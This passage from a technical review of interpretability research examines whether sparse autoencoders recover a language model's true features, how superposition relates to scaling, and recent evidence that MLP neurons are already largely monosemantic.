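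The L1 penalty also makes latents too small. For a feature of strength 1 that occurs alone, a latent with value f gives a loss of (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. Top-k SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest latents for each input. BatchTopK SAEs keep an average of k latents per input across a batch, and JumpReLU SAEs set every latent below a learned threshold to zero.

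### The 2023 demonstration

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 directions, and they studied one with 4,096 most closely.

One of the dictionary's latents responded to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which this latent was active, and 98% of those on which its value exceeded 5. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. In a second model, trained from a different random start, the researchers found a latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with the first one's.

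This is good evidence that a dictionary can isolate a feature that no neuron isolates. It is weaker evidence about the typical latent, because the researchers chose detailed examples that were easy to test. They also found no satisfactory single measure of a dictionary's quality and relied partly on inspecting latents by hand.

They preferred SAEs to more powerful methods partly because SAEs can handle very large datasets. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the model itself cannot use. An SAE's encoder resembles a layer of the model, so its ability to recover features should be similar to the model's.

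#### Why squared error does not favour merging

Bricken and colleagues found that language-model training can favour neurons that merge features. SAE training lacks this incentive because it minimises squared error against a fixed target. In the earlier example of four features, A, B, C and D, that never occur together, squared error did not favour a mixed neuron. Likewise, if the four features produce perpendicular activation vectors of length 1, an SAE with a single latent has the same error whether the latent fires for A alone or for both A and B.

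The L1 penalty breaks the tie in favour of the clean latent because its average value is lower, at 0.29 compared with 0.50 for the merged one. Under cross-entropy, a small penalty would not have removed the merged neuron's advantage.

Training a language model can change which features it represents, but training an SAE can't change the activations it has to reconstruct. If those activations distinguish feature A from feature B, merging the two always leaves some reconstruction error.

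### Correlated features and the wrong sparsity

The example assumes that the four features never occur together. If features are correlated, mixing them can reduce squared error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed this with artificial activations in *Sparse but Wrong*. They gave five features perpendicular directions in 20 dimensions and made each active on 40% of inputs, so two were active on average. The first feature tended to occur with each of the others.

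An SAE with an average of two active latents learned all five directions exactly. With an average of 1.8, it added a component of the first feature's direction to the latents for the other four, even though training had started from the correct solution. When the first feature instead tended not to occur with the others, the added component was negative. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might similarly contain a negative component of a "Harry Potter" feature's direction.

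Mixing reduces the error because one latent can partly make up for another that the limit excludes. Suppose the first feature is present in half the cases where the second is, but the limit leaves no room for the first feature's latent. Adding half of the first feature's direction to the second feature's latent gives an error of one half whether the first feature is present or not, so the mean squared error falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

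In a larger test, 50 features had perpendicular directions and 11 were active on average. With a limit of five active latents, the reconstruction error was 4.88 for the true dictionary and 2.73 for the trained one. Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity, which here would lead them to reject the correct dictionary. Allowing too many active latents also caused mixing, but many latents remained correct.

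The features in these experiments did not overlap, so the SAEs introduced mixing that was not in the activations. A dictionary can therefore separate features less well than the layer it was trained on, even when it has a latent for every feature.

In a real language model, the right number of active latents is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest choosing the number at which the latents that should be inactive have the smallest dot products with the activations. This method gave the correct number, 11, in their larger test. In the language model Gemma-2-2B, its result agreed with the number at which latents best tracked known concepts. By this standard, most SAEs in common use allow too few active latents.

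### Low error without the right features

An SAE can also reconstruct activations perfectly without finding any of the features. If u and v are any two perpendicular directions in a two-dimensional layer, four latents with directions u, −u, v and −v can reconstruct every activation exactly, because the ReLU sends the positive part of each coordinate to one latent and the negative part to the opposite latent. This works whatever the true feature directions are. In a layer of 768 dimensions, the same construction works with 1,536 latents.

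Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat this as a general problem of non-identifiability: many different dictionaries can achieve the same minimum error. Their analysis omits the L1 penalty, which can favour the correct dictionary. For example, if the features lie along the axes but the dictionary directions u and v are at 45 degrees to them, representing a feature of strength 1 requires two latents with activations totalling 1.41, instead of one latent with an activation of 1. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point to classical results showing that sufficiently sparse and varied data determine the dictionary. But training may still fail to find it.

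#### How training gets stuck

Tang and colleagues attribute some of these failures to the shape of the loss. They analyse an approximation of it that counts only inputs with a single active feature, and prove that this approximation is piecewise biconvex. As long as the features each latent responds to don't change, finding the best decoder for a given encoder, or the best encoder for a given decoder, is an ordinary least-squares problem with no false minima.

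Finding the encoder and decoder together is harder than finding either alone. With one encoder weight e, one decoder weight c and a target of 1, the loss is (1 − ec)². This is convex in each weight separately but not in both together, because it is zero when both weights are 1 and when both are −1, but rises to 1 at the midpoint, where both are 0.

Training can therefore stop at a point where changing either part alone would not help. In an example from Tang and colleagues, two features have perpendicular directions and the SAE has two latents. The first latent responds to both features and reconstructs each as (1/2, 1/2), while the second never fires. The total error is 1, although zero is possible. Adjusting the first latent can't reduce the error, because a single direction can rebuild only one of the two dimensions. The second latent gets no gradient from the reconstruction error because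 it is never active.

They prove that such points exist for every grouping of the features that an encoder can produce, provided at least one group contains several features. They do not show how often training ends at such a point.

One remedy, used by Bricken and colleagues, is to reset dead latents so that they respond to inputs the SAE reconstructs poorly. When Tang and colleagues did this for an SAE with 131,072 latents, trained on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, the SAE reached a lower loss.

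#### A benchmark with known features

To measure recovery directly, Tang and colleagues generated activations from known features in 768 dimensions. In the standard version, each feature was active on 1% of inputs, and no two feature directions had a dot product above 0.1. The SAEs had 16,000 latents, far more than the number of features. They counted a feature as recovered if the cosine similarity between its direction and some latent's readout vector was above a threshold of 0.9 or 0.95.

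The paper also tests anchoring, which adds a penalty that keeps some latents close to feature directions the researcher already knows. With 800 features, ordinary ReLU SAEs recovered none, while the paper reports 100% recovery when 100 known features were used as anchors. Reported recovery fell to 86% for 1,000 features and 9% for 1,400.

These anchored results are unreliable. For 800 features, the average cosine similarity of the best match was only 0.44, which is impossible if every feature had a match above 0.9. The paper's main comparison also gives a recovery rate of zero, not 86%, for anchored ReLU SAEs with 1,000 features:

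| SAE | Recovered without anchors | Recovered with anchors | Average best match without anchors | Average best match with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0% | 0% | 0.205 | 0.246 |
| JumpReLU | 0% | 0% | 0.237 | 0.333 |
| Top-k | 84.9% | 87.6% | 0.983 | 0.986 |
| BatchTopK | 84.8% | 89.4% | 0.981 | 0.988 |

With 16,000 random directions, the average best match would be about 0.15, so the ReLU SAEs did only slightly better than chance. Top-k SAEs did well without anchors and recovered all 1,000 features when k was 32 (an average input had about ten active features). How sparsity was enforced therefore mattered much more than the anchors, and ordinary training failed completely only for certain kinds of SAE.

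Anchors seemed more useful for CLIP image representations, where the average best match of a top-k SAE rose from 0.52 to 0.85. But the true features were unknown, so class averages served both as anchors and as the standard for judging recovery. Anchoring also requires knowing some of the features in advance.

### Testing the dictionary separately from the encoder

An SAE may learn the right feature directions and still return the wrong feature strengths. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive an exact solution for a simplified SAE that has no biases or L1 penalty and uses the same vectors in its encoder and decoder. For some arrangements found in toy models, such as opposite pairs, the true feature directions form an optimal dictionary.

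In one of the paper's examples, the first feature has its own axis, and the other two point in opposite directions along a second axis. When the true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0.

In this example, strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 produce the same activation vector as the original strengths. No method could tell the two sets apart, so the example does not show a fault in the SAE. Three directions 120 degrees apart are a fairer test. With those directions, this SAE acts like the simple ReLU readout described earlier, which missed a feature that comparing all three readings could recover.

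Cui and colleagues prove full recovery only when almost every input has at most one active feature and no two feature directions have a positive dot product. The second condition limits the guarantee to twice as many features as dimensions. For less sparse features, they propose giving less weight to the reconstruction of neurons that mix more features, which they report made latents more interpretable.

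Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested the dictionary and the encoder separately. When they gave their per-input sparse inference the true directions, the strengths it estimated had a correlation of at least 0.83 with the true strengths in every test. When they gave it directions that SAEs had learned, it hardly improved on the SAEs' own latents, even when it started from those latents. The main problem was therefore that the dictionary contained the wrong directions.

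More training data did not solve the problem for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In a test with 100 features, ten of them active at a time, in 47 dimensions, a classical method that alternates between estimating the features' strengths and updating their directions raised its correlation from about 0.5 to 0.98 once it had 1,000 samples. The SAEs remained well behind it however much data they had.

This test was much harder than Tang and colleagues' benchmark. By the rule of 2k ln(n/k), nonlinear recovery needs about 46 of the 47 dimensions available here, but only about 92 of the 768 in the benchmark. This may partly explain why top-k SAEs did so much better on the benchmark.

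The classical method also failed at larger sizes. With 5,000 features, the directions it found had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones. With 10,000 features, the strengths it estimated had a correlation of about 0.3 with the true ones.

For real language models, Barin-Pacela and colleagues could only compare task performance. Across eight text-classification tasks using Gemma-2-2B activations, classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy with the classical method, 94.6% with a top-k SAE and 95.6% with the raw activations. Expansion made little difference here, probably because a linear readout could already extract most of the relevant information.

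### Splitting and absorption

Even perfect training may produce the wrong dictionary if the objective favours it. In a small dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text. In larger dictionaries, it split into separate latents for different kinds of base64 text, such as digits and letters. In a related effect called absorption, a general latent fails to fire on some of the inputs it should cover. For example, a latent for words that start with S may not fire on "short" because a latent specific to that word fires instead.

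Dorrell's theory of optimal dictionaries explains both effects as ways of lowering the L1 penalty. Suppose "dog" and "labrador" have perpendicular directions of length 1. Every labrador is a dog, so an image of a labrador produces the sum of the two directions. Separate latents for the two features rebuild this vector with a value of 1 each, for a total penalty of 2λ. If the labrador latent instead points along the sum, it can rebuild the vector on its own with a value of 1.41, which lowers the penalty to 1.41λ without changing the error.

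Nothing gets worse on other inputs, because "labrador" never occurs without "dog". But the dog latent now fires for every dog except labradors. More generally, Dorrell proves that an optimal dictionary never contains a latent that is active only when another latent is active. A general feature and a special case of it cannot satisfy this rule, though features that vary independently can.

Dorrell checked the rule on about 14 million pairs of latents from an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, and found no violations on the kind of text used in training but some on French Wikipedia and computer code. The lack of a hierarchy among an SAE's latents is therefore weak evidence that the network has none.

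Tang and colleagues instead explain absorption as one of the points where training gets stuck. If they are right, better optimisation should reduce it, whereas Dorrell's theory implies that better optimisation of the same loss could increase it. The labrador calculation supports Dorrell for SAEs with an L1 penalty but doesn't settle the question for other types of SAE. Dorrell's theory also ignores the limits of a one-pass encoder.

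The penalty can also split one feature between two latents. If a feature's value is spread evenly between −1 and 1, a single latent that measures its distance from −1 averages 1. With two latents, one for positive values and one for negative values, their sum averages 0.5. Dorrell shows that this split is best for a feature that is above its minimum more than half the time, and cites pairs of opposite latents in SAEs trained on Gemma 2.

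Widening the dictionary can make splitting worse. Whenever two latents with different directions combine to rebuild an activation vector, a single new latent in that vector's direction could rebuild it with a lower penalty. With unlimited latents, one optimal dictionary has a latent for each distinct direction in the data, measured from the bias. Its latents would describe particular inputs or combinations of features instead of single features. Dorrell's result concerns ideal dictionaries, so it doesn't establish how wide a practical SAE can be before this becomes a problem.

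### Scores that random directions can match

Because the true features of a language model are unknown, researchers usually rely on indirect scores, such as how easily people or other models can describe a latent. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests, partly random SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones. After 10% of training, reconstruction in one JumpReLU SAE was barely improving, but most decoder directions were still very close to their random starting points.

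Partly random top-k SAEs also remained competitive with trained ones on Gemma-2-2B. Korznikov and colleagues had found that top-k SAEs recovered features well from artificial data, but concluded that this success did not carry over to real activations. The high recovery rates in Tang and colleagues' benchmark may not carry over either.

These results show that a good interpretability score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's own features. They do not show that training finds nothing, because the partly random SAEs still had trained components, and a trained encoder can make good use of random decoder directions.

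### Agreement between networks

Comparisons of separately trained networks are more encouraging. Two networks may represent the same features but mix them differently in their neurons. If a neuron in one network responds to a single feature and its best match in the other mixes three equally, their correlation is only 1/√3, or about 0.58. Separating the features should raise this correlation, and Longon and colleagues found that it did in all but the smallest of the toy networks described earlier.

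Longon and colleagues then compared image classifiers with the same architecture but different random starts. In both vision transformer layers they tested, SAE latents matched across networks better than neurons did. In ResNet50, latents matched better than neurons in a late layer but worse in a middle one. They suggest that features in the middle layer may already have been fairly separate, so the SAE's errors outweighed its benefits.

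SAE latents from one network were also generally better than its neurons at predicting the other network's neurons by linear regression. They improved predictions of human brain responses to photographs by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the vision transformer. Some of this gain could come from the SAE's nonlinear step alone, because linear regression can already undo any mixing that a linear map can.

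When Longon and colleagues used SAE latents for both networks, the regression scores were usually lower than those for neurons. They suspect that reconstruction errors from the two SAEs accumulate. The SAEs may also have learned partly different dictionaries. The matching results therefore suggest that SAEs recover some shared structure, but not that they recover a complete set of true features.

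To give each of many features its own latent, a dictionary needs more directions than the layer has dimensions, as Park and colleagues say. Whether a dictionary that wide separates the features depends on how it is optimised. The ReLU and top-k SAEs in Tang and colleagues' benchmark all had 16,000 latents, but their recovery rates ranged from zero to 85% on the same kind of data.

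## Whether trained networks hold more features than dimensions

The argument for widening a representation applies only to a network with a bottleneck, meaning that it has more features than dimensions. The experimenter chooses the number of features in a toy model, but nobody knows the number in a trained network, so researchers have to infer a bottleneck from indirect signs.

Polysemantic neurons and interpretable SAE latents are the most familiar signs that a network holds more features than dimensions, but both are weak evidence. Even when there are enough dimensions for every feature, a neuron can respond to several features because the features are rotated relative to the neurons, because mixing them suits the computation, or because of chance in the starting weights (incidental polysemanticity).

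The number of latents is no better as evidence that a network holds more features than dimensions. Templeton and colleagues had about 12 million latents in use for one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, surely far more than the layer has dimensions. But they chose the size of the dictionary, and a smaller one would have given a smaller count. Borobia and colleagues also fitted an overcomplete dictionary to a randomly initialised copy of a language model, which had learned nothing. The fact that people can describe the latents doesn't add much support, since partly random SAEs score almost as well on interpretability.

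Better evidence would be a single readout that recovers more than d properties from a layer of width d, when no property can be predicted from the others. The output layer of a language model comes close, because it has to tell apart more than 50,000 tokens using at most a few thousand numbers.

### Loss and width

A language model's last step takes the dot product of the activation vector with a separate vector for each token, and a larger result makes that token more probable. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) treated the tokens as features and examined these token vectors in four families of open models. None had a length near zero, so the models represent every token. Because there are more tokens than dimensions, the vectors have to overlap.

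The output layer is a real case of more features than dimensions, but an easy one, because only one token comes next. The readout just has to find the largest dot product, and two dimensions would be enough for that. If 50,000 vectors of equal length point in different directions around a circle, a vector along any one of them has its largest dot product with that one. The output layer therefore gives little information about earlier layers, where many features may be active together.

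Liu and colleagues also argue that overlap explains why wider models have lower loss. They used a toy model like Elhage and colleagues', but with some features much more common than others. By changing the weight decay, they could make the network either drop the rare features or keep every feature, with overlapping directions.

When the network drops features, its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the dropped ones. How quickly the loss falls with width then depends on how quickly frequencies fall from common features to rare ones. When the network keeps every feature, the loss comes mainly from squared overlaps, which are typically about 1/d, so the loss falls as 1/d for a wide range of frequencies. In toy networks with 10,240 features, Liu and colleagues fitted the loss as a constant divided by a power of the width. The exponents were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three very different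 sets of frequencies. (If the frequencies fall steeply enough, the exponent rises above 1.)

The two cases lead to different predictions for language, where a token's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. With 50,000 tokens, doubling the width from 768 to 1,536 would reduce the loss from dropped tokens by only about 17% but would halve the loss from overlap.

Liu and colleagues fitted the formula to real models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, which had between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. They added a constant to account for the part of the loss that doesn't depend on model size. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, and published results for another family, Chinchilla, implied 0.88 ± 0.06. Both are much closer to the prediction for overlap than to the one for dropped tokens.

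#### What the exponent leaves unproved

The fit has 18 parameters, 16 of which are separate constants for each combination of model family and dataset. A shared exponent near 1 is still informative, but it doesn't identify the cause.

One problem is that the wider models are also deeper. In the Chinchilla family, the number of parameters grows as the width to the power 2.52. The number of parameters is also roughly proportional to the depth times the square of the width, so doubling the width comes with about 43% more layers. Liu and colleagues accept that depth probably accounts for part of the improvement, but they don't know how that part depends on depth.

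Another mechanism could produce an exponent of 1. Liu and colleagues cite a model in which many neurons do the same task with independent noise. Averaging d of them divides the variance by d, so the loss falls as 1/d without any overlapping features. They think this applies mainly to networks with spare capacity. That is plausible for language models, but the fit can't test it.

They also found that the mean squared overlap between token directions was roughly 1/d. But random directions have the same average, so an untrained output layer would give the same result. A more convincing experiment would train language models of different widths at the same depth and vary the amount of overlap separately, as the toy experiments did.

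Even if overlap is the right explanation, we can't infer the number of features from the exponent, because once features greatly outnumber dimensions, adding more barely changes the smallest possible overlap.

### Cleaner neurons than expected

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition. Neurons in many recent language models can have positive or negative activations, and Cammarata assessed the two signs, or poles, of each neuron separately. In the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job and about 7% had two related jobs. Cammarata did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

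Cammarata calls these audits preliminary. The percentages depend on how weak an activation one counts and on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Much of the apparent mixing seems to come from neurons that start responding to related things during training. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

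Assessing the poles separately also makes a clean result easier to get. Toy models often represent two unrelated features as opposite directions on one neuron. This is superposition, but each pole would count as clean. A layer could therefore hold twice as many features as neurons even if every pole represented exactly one feature.

The essay's evidence from image networks is more direct evidence about the cause of mixing. Some of the best-known mixed neurons came from InceptionV1, an image classifier, and almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata changed the architecture but kept the model size and training data the same, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. The redesigned networks stayed easy to interpret over a 300-fold range of sizes. This is good evidence that a lack of neurons did not cause the mixing in InceptionV1,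 although it relies on Cammarata's judgement of what is interpretable. Park and colleagues' CNN is also an image classifier, so its mixed neurons may have a similar cause.

#### Sparsity and selectivity

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed up in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* with a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in its experts to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one role that accounted for nearly all of their effect, though some were polysemantic. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a weak test of whether a neuron mixes features, because a description can list two unrelated roles.

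*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAEs do.

The evidence is less consistent across models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss at 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. These counts don't measure how many jobs each neuron does. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the way the router sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet run that check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, nor tested the 90% estimate.

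#### Judging neurons by their outputs

Most earlier studies judged a neuron by the inputs that activate it, but Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what it contributes to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on text about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and also on text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, so the neuron looks polysemantic when judged by them, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases, which is to make the token "John" more likely.

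In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is probably the strongest evidence against widespread mixing in these neurons, because a neuron shared by unrelated features would normally promote all of them whenever it fired. The result depends on the J-lens, the study's method for interpreting a neuron's output, which could miss some of what later layers use. The study also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so a neuron can have a single function that other neurons share.

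### Clean neurons and the residual stream

These studies concern the hidden layers of MLPs, which are usually several times wider than the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to that stream. As in the sparse transformers discussed earlier, these vectors have to overlap when neurons outnumber the stream's dimensions, however cleanly the neurons separate features.

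The earlier ReLU example shows how each neuron can respond to only one feature while the stream holds more features than dimensions. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to a dimension of the stream for French, another subtracts 1 from the same dimension for computer code, and two ReLU neurons in the next layer read the positive and negative parts. As long as French and code don't occur together, each of the four neurons responds to only one feature, even though the two features share a dimension.

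Small overlaps can add up to substantial cross-talk in a real model. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers with 21,504 neurons each, and its residual stream has 5,376 dimensions. The root-mean-square overlap between the output vectors of one layer's neurons is therefore at least 0.012. inneratom-ai's count implies that about 4,600 neurons per layer matter on each token. If they all had equally strong activations with random signs, the typical cross-talk would be about 0.8, against a signal of 1. Actual activations vary widely, so the strongest neurons would stand out much better than this, and many of the weakest would be unreadable on their own.

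Clean neurons thus make a bottleneck in the residual stream more likely, at least if the neurons have distinct functions. If many have related functions, as neurons for correlated features would, the stream may need far fewer dimensions than there are neurons.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, because overlap in both places would create too much noise and the stream needs compression more. Linsefors also notes that a method for splitting trained weights into components yielded fewer active MLP components than neurons.

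Theory gives some reason to expect the residual stream to tolerate more overlap between features than MLP neurons do. According to Shi and colleagues, Adler and Shavit (2024) showed that for certain families of true-or-false tasks with sparse inputs, a fixed-depth network that can compute every task in the family needs more width than a layer that only stores the answers. The residual stream mainly stores and carries information, while MLP neurons compute.

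Overlap in the stream also makes a network's connections harder to interpret. The effect of one feature on another in a later layer depends on the dot product between the vector that writes the first and the vector that reads the second. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, note that even a perfect set of features would have some spurious connections, because the features must pass through a narrow stream. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections linked features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Anthropic's researchers suspected interference but had no further evidence for it in that model.

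Bricken and colleagues fitted their dictionary to MLP neurons, while Templeton and colleagues fitted theirs to the residual stream. If MLP neurons mostly represent single features, the case for a dictionary is much weaker in MLP layers than in the stream. The MLP's hidden layer would then already be a wider, fairly sparse representation of the stream's contents, produced by ordinary training.

### Features with several dimensions

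So far each feature has had one direction, but some features seem to need more. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, mentions earlier work in which language models represented the days of the week as a ring. The plane containing the ring is a bottleneck if each day is a separate feature, because it then holds seven features in two dimensions. But if the day of the week is a single two-dimensional feature, the plane has exactly enough room.

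When features can have several dimensions, they can occupy perpendicular subspaces only if the sum of their dimensions is no greater than the layer's width. A layer could therefore have many more nameable properties than dimensions and still be wide enough for its features to occupy perpendicular subspaces.

SAEs can't establish how many features a network holds, because they can split a single curved feature almost indefinitely. Suppose a feature takes every position on a circle of radius 1, and an SAE reconstructs each point exactly from the two nearest of its evenly spaced latents. With four latents, their values sum to 1.27 on average. With eight, the average is 1.05, and with 24 it is about 1.01. Adding latents therefore lowers the L1 penalty, even though the data contain only one circular feature.

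In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) model a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that assigns each new latent to whichever feature reduces the loss most. Dividing a common curved feature more finely can then reduce the loss more than representing a rare feature for the first time. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and nearly all the other latents went to a single curved feature.

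Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way, because nobody knows the frequencies or shapes of the true features. When they let the points vary in distance from the centre as well as in direction, their SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents much earlier. If real features vary in the same way, the problem may be small.

Features with several dimensions can still fit the linear picture. In a July 2024 note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability site, Chris Olah argued that it matters more whether features combine by addition and scaling than whether each has one dimension.

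Hewitt's experiments challenge even that weaker assumption. Hewitt trained a single steering vector (a vector added to a model's activations to change its behaviour) that produced a different behaviour at each of four lengths. In the additive model, changing a vector's length should change only the strength of the same features. But Hewitt optimised the vector to have this effect, so the result shows how a model can respond to an artificial input and is weaker evidence about how it stores its own features.

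The number of features also depends on how finely one divides concepts. Cammarata found that a small image network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks had neurons for specific kinds. Elhage and colleagues proposed defining a feature as whatever a sufficiently large network would give its own neuron. By that definition, the small network has too few neurons for all the car features. Cammarata interprets the small network as having learned a coarser concept. One could test this by trying to recover the specific kind of car from the small network's activations. If no readout can do so, the network has discarded the distinction instead of storing it in superposition.
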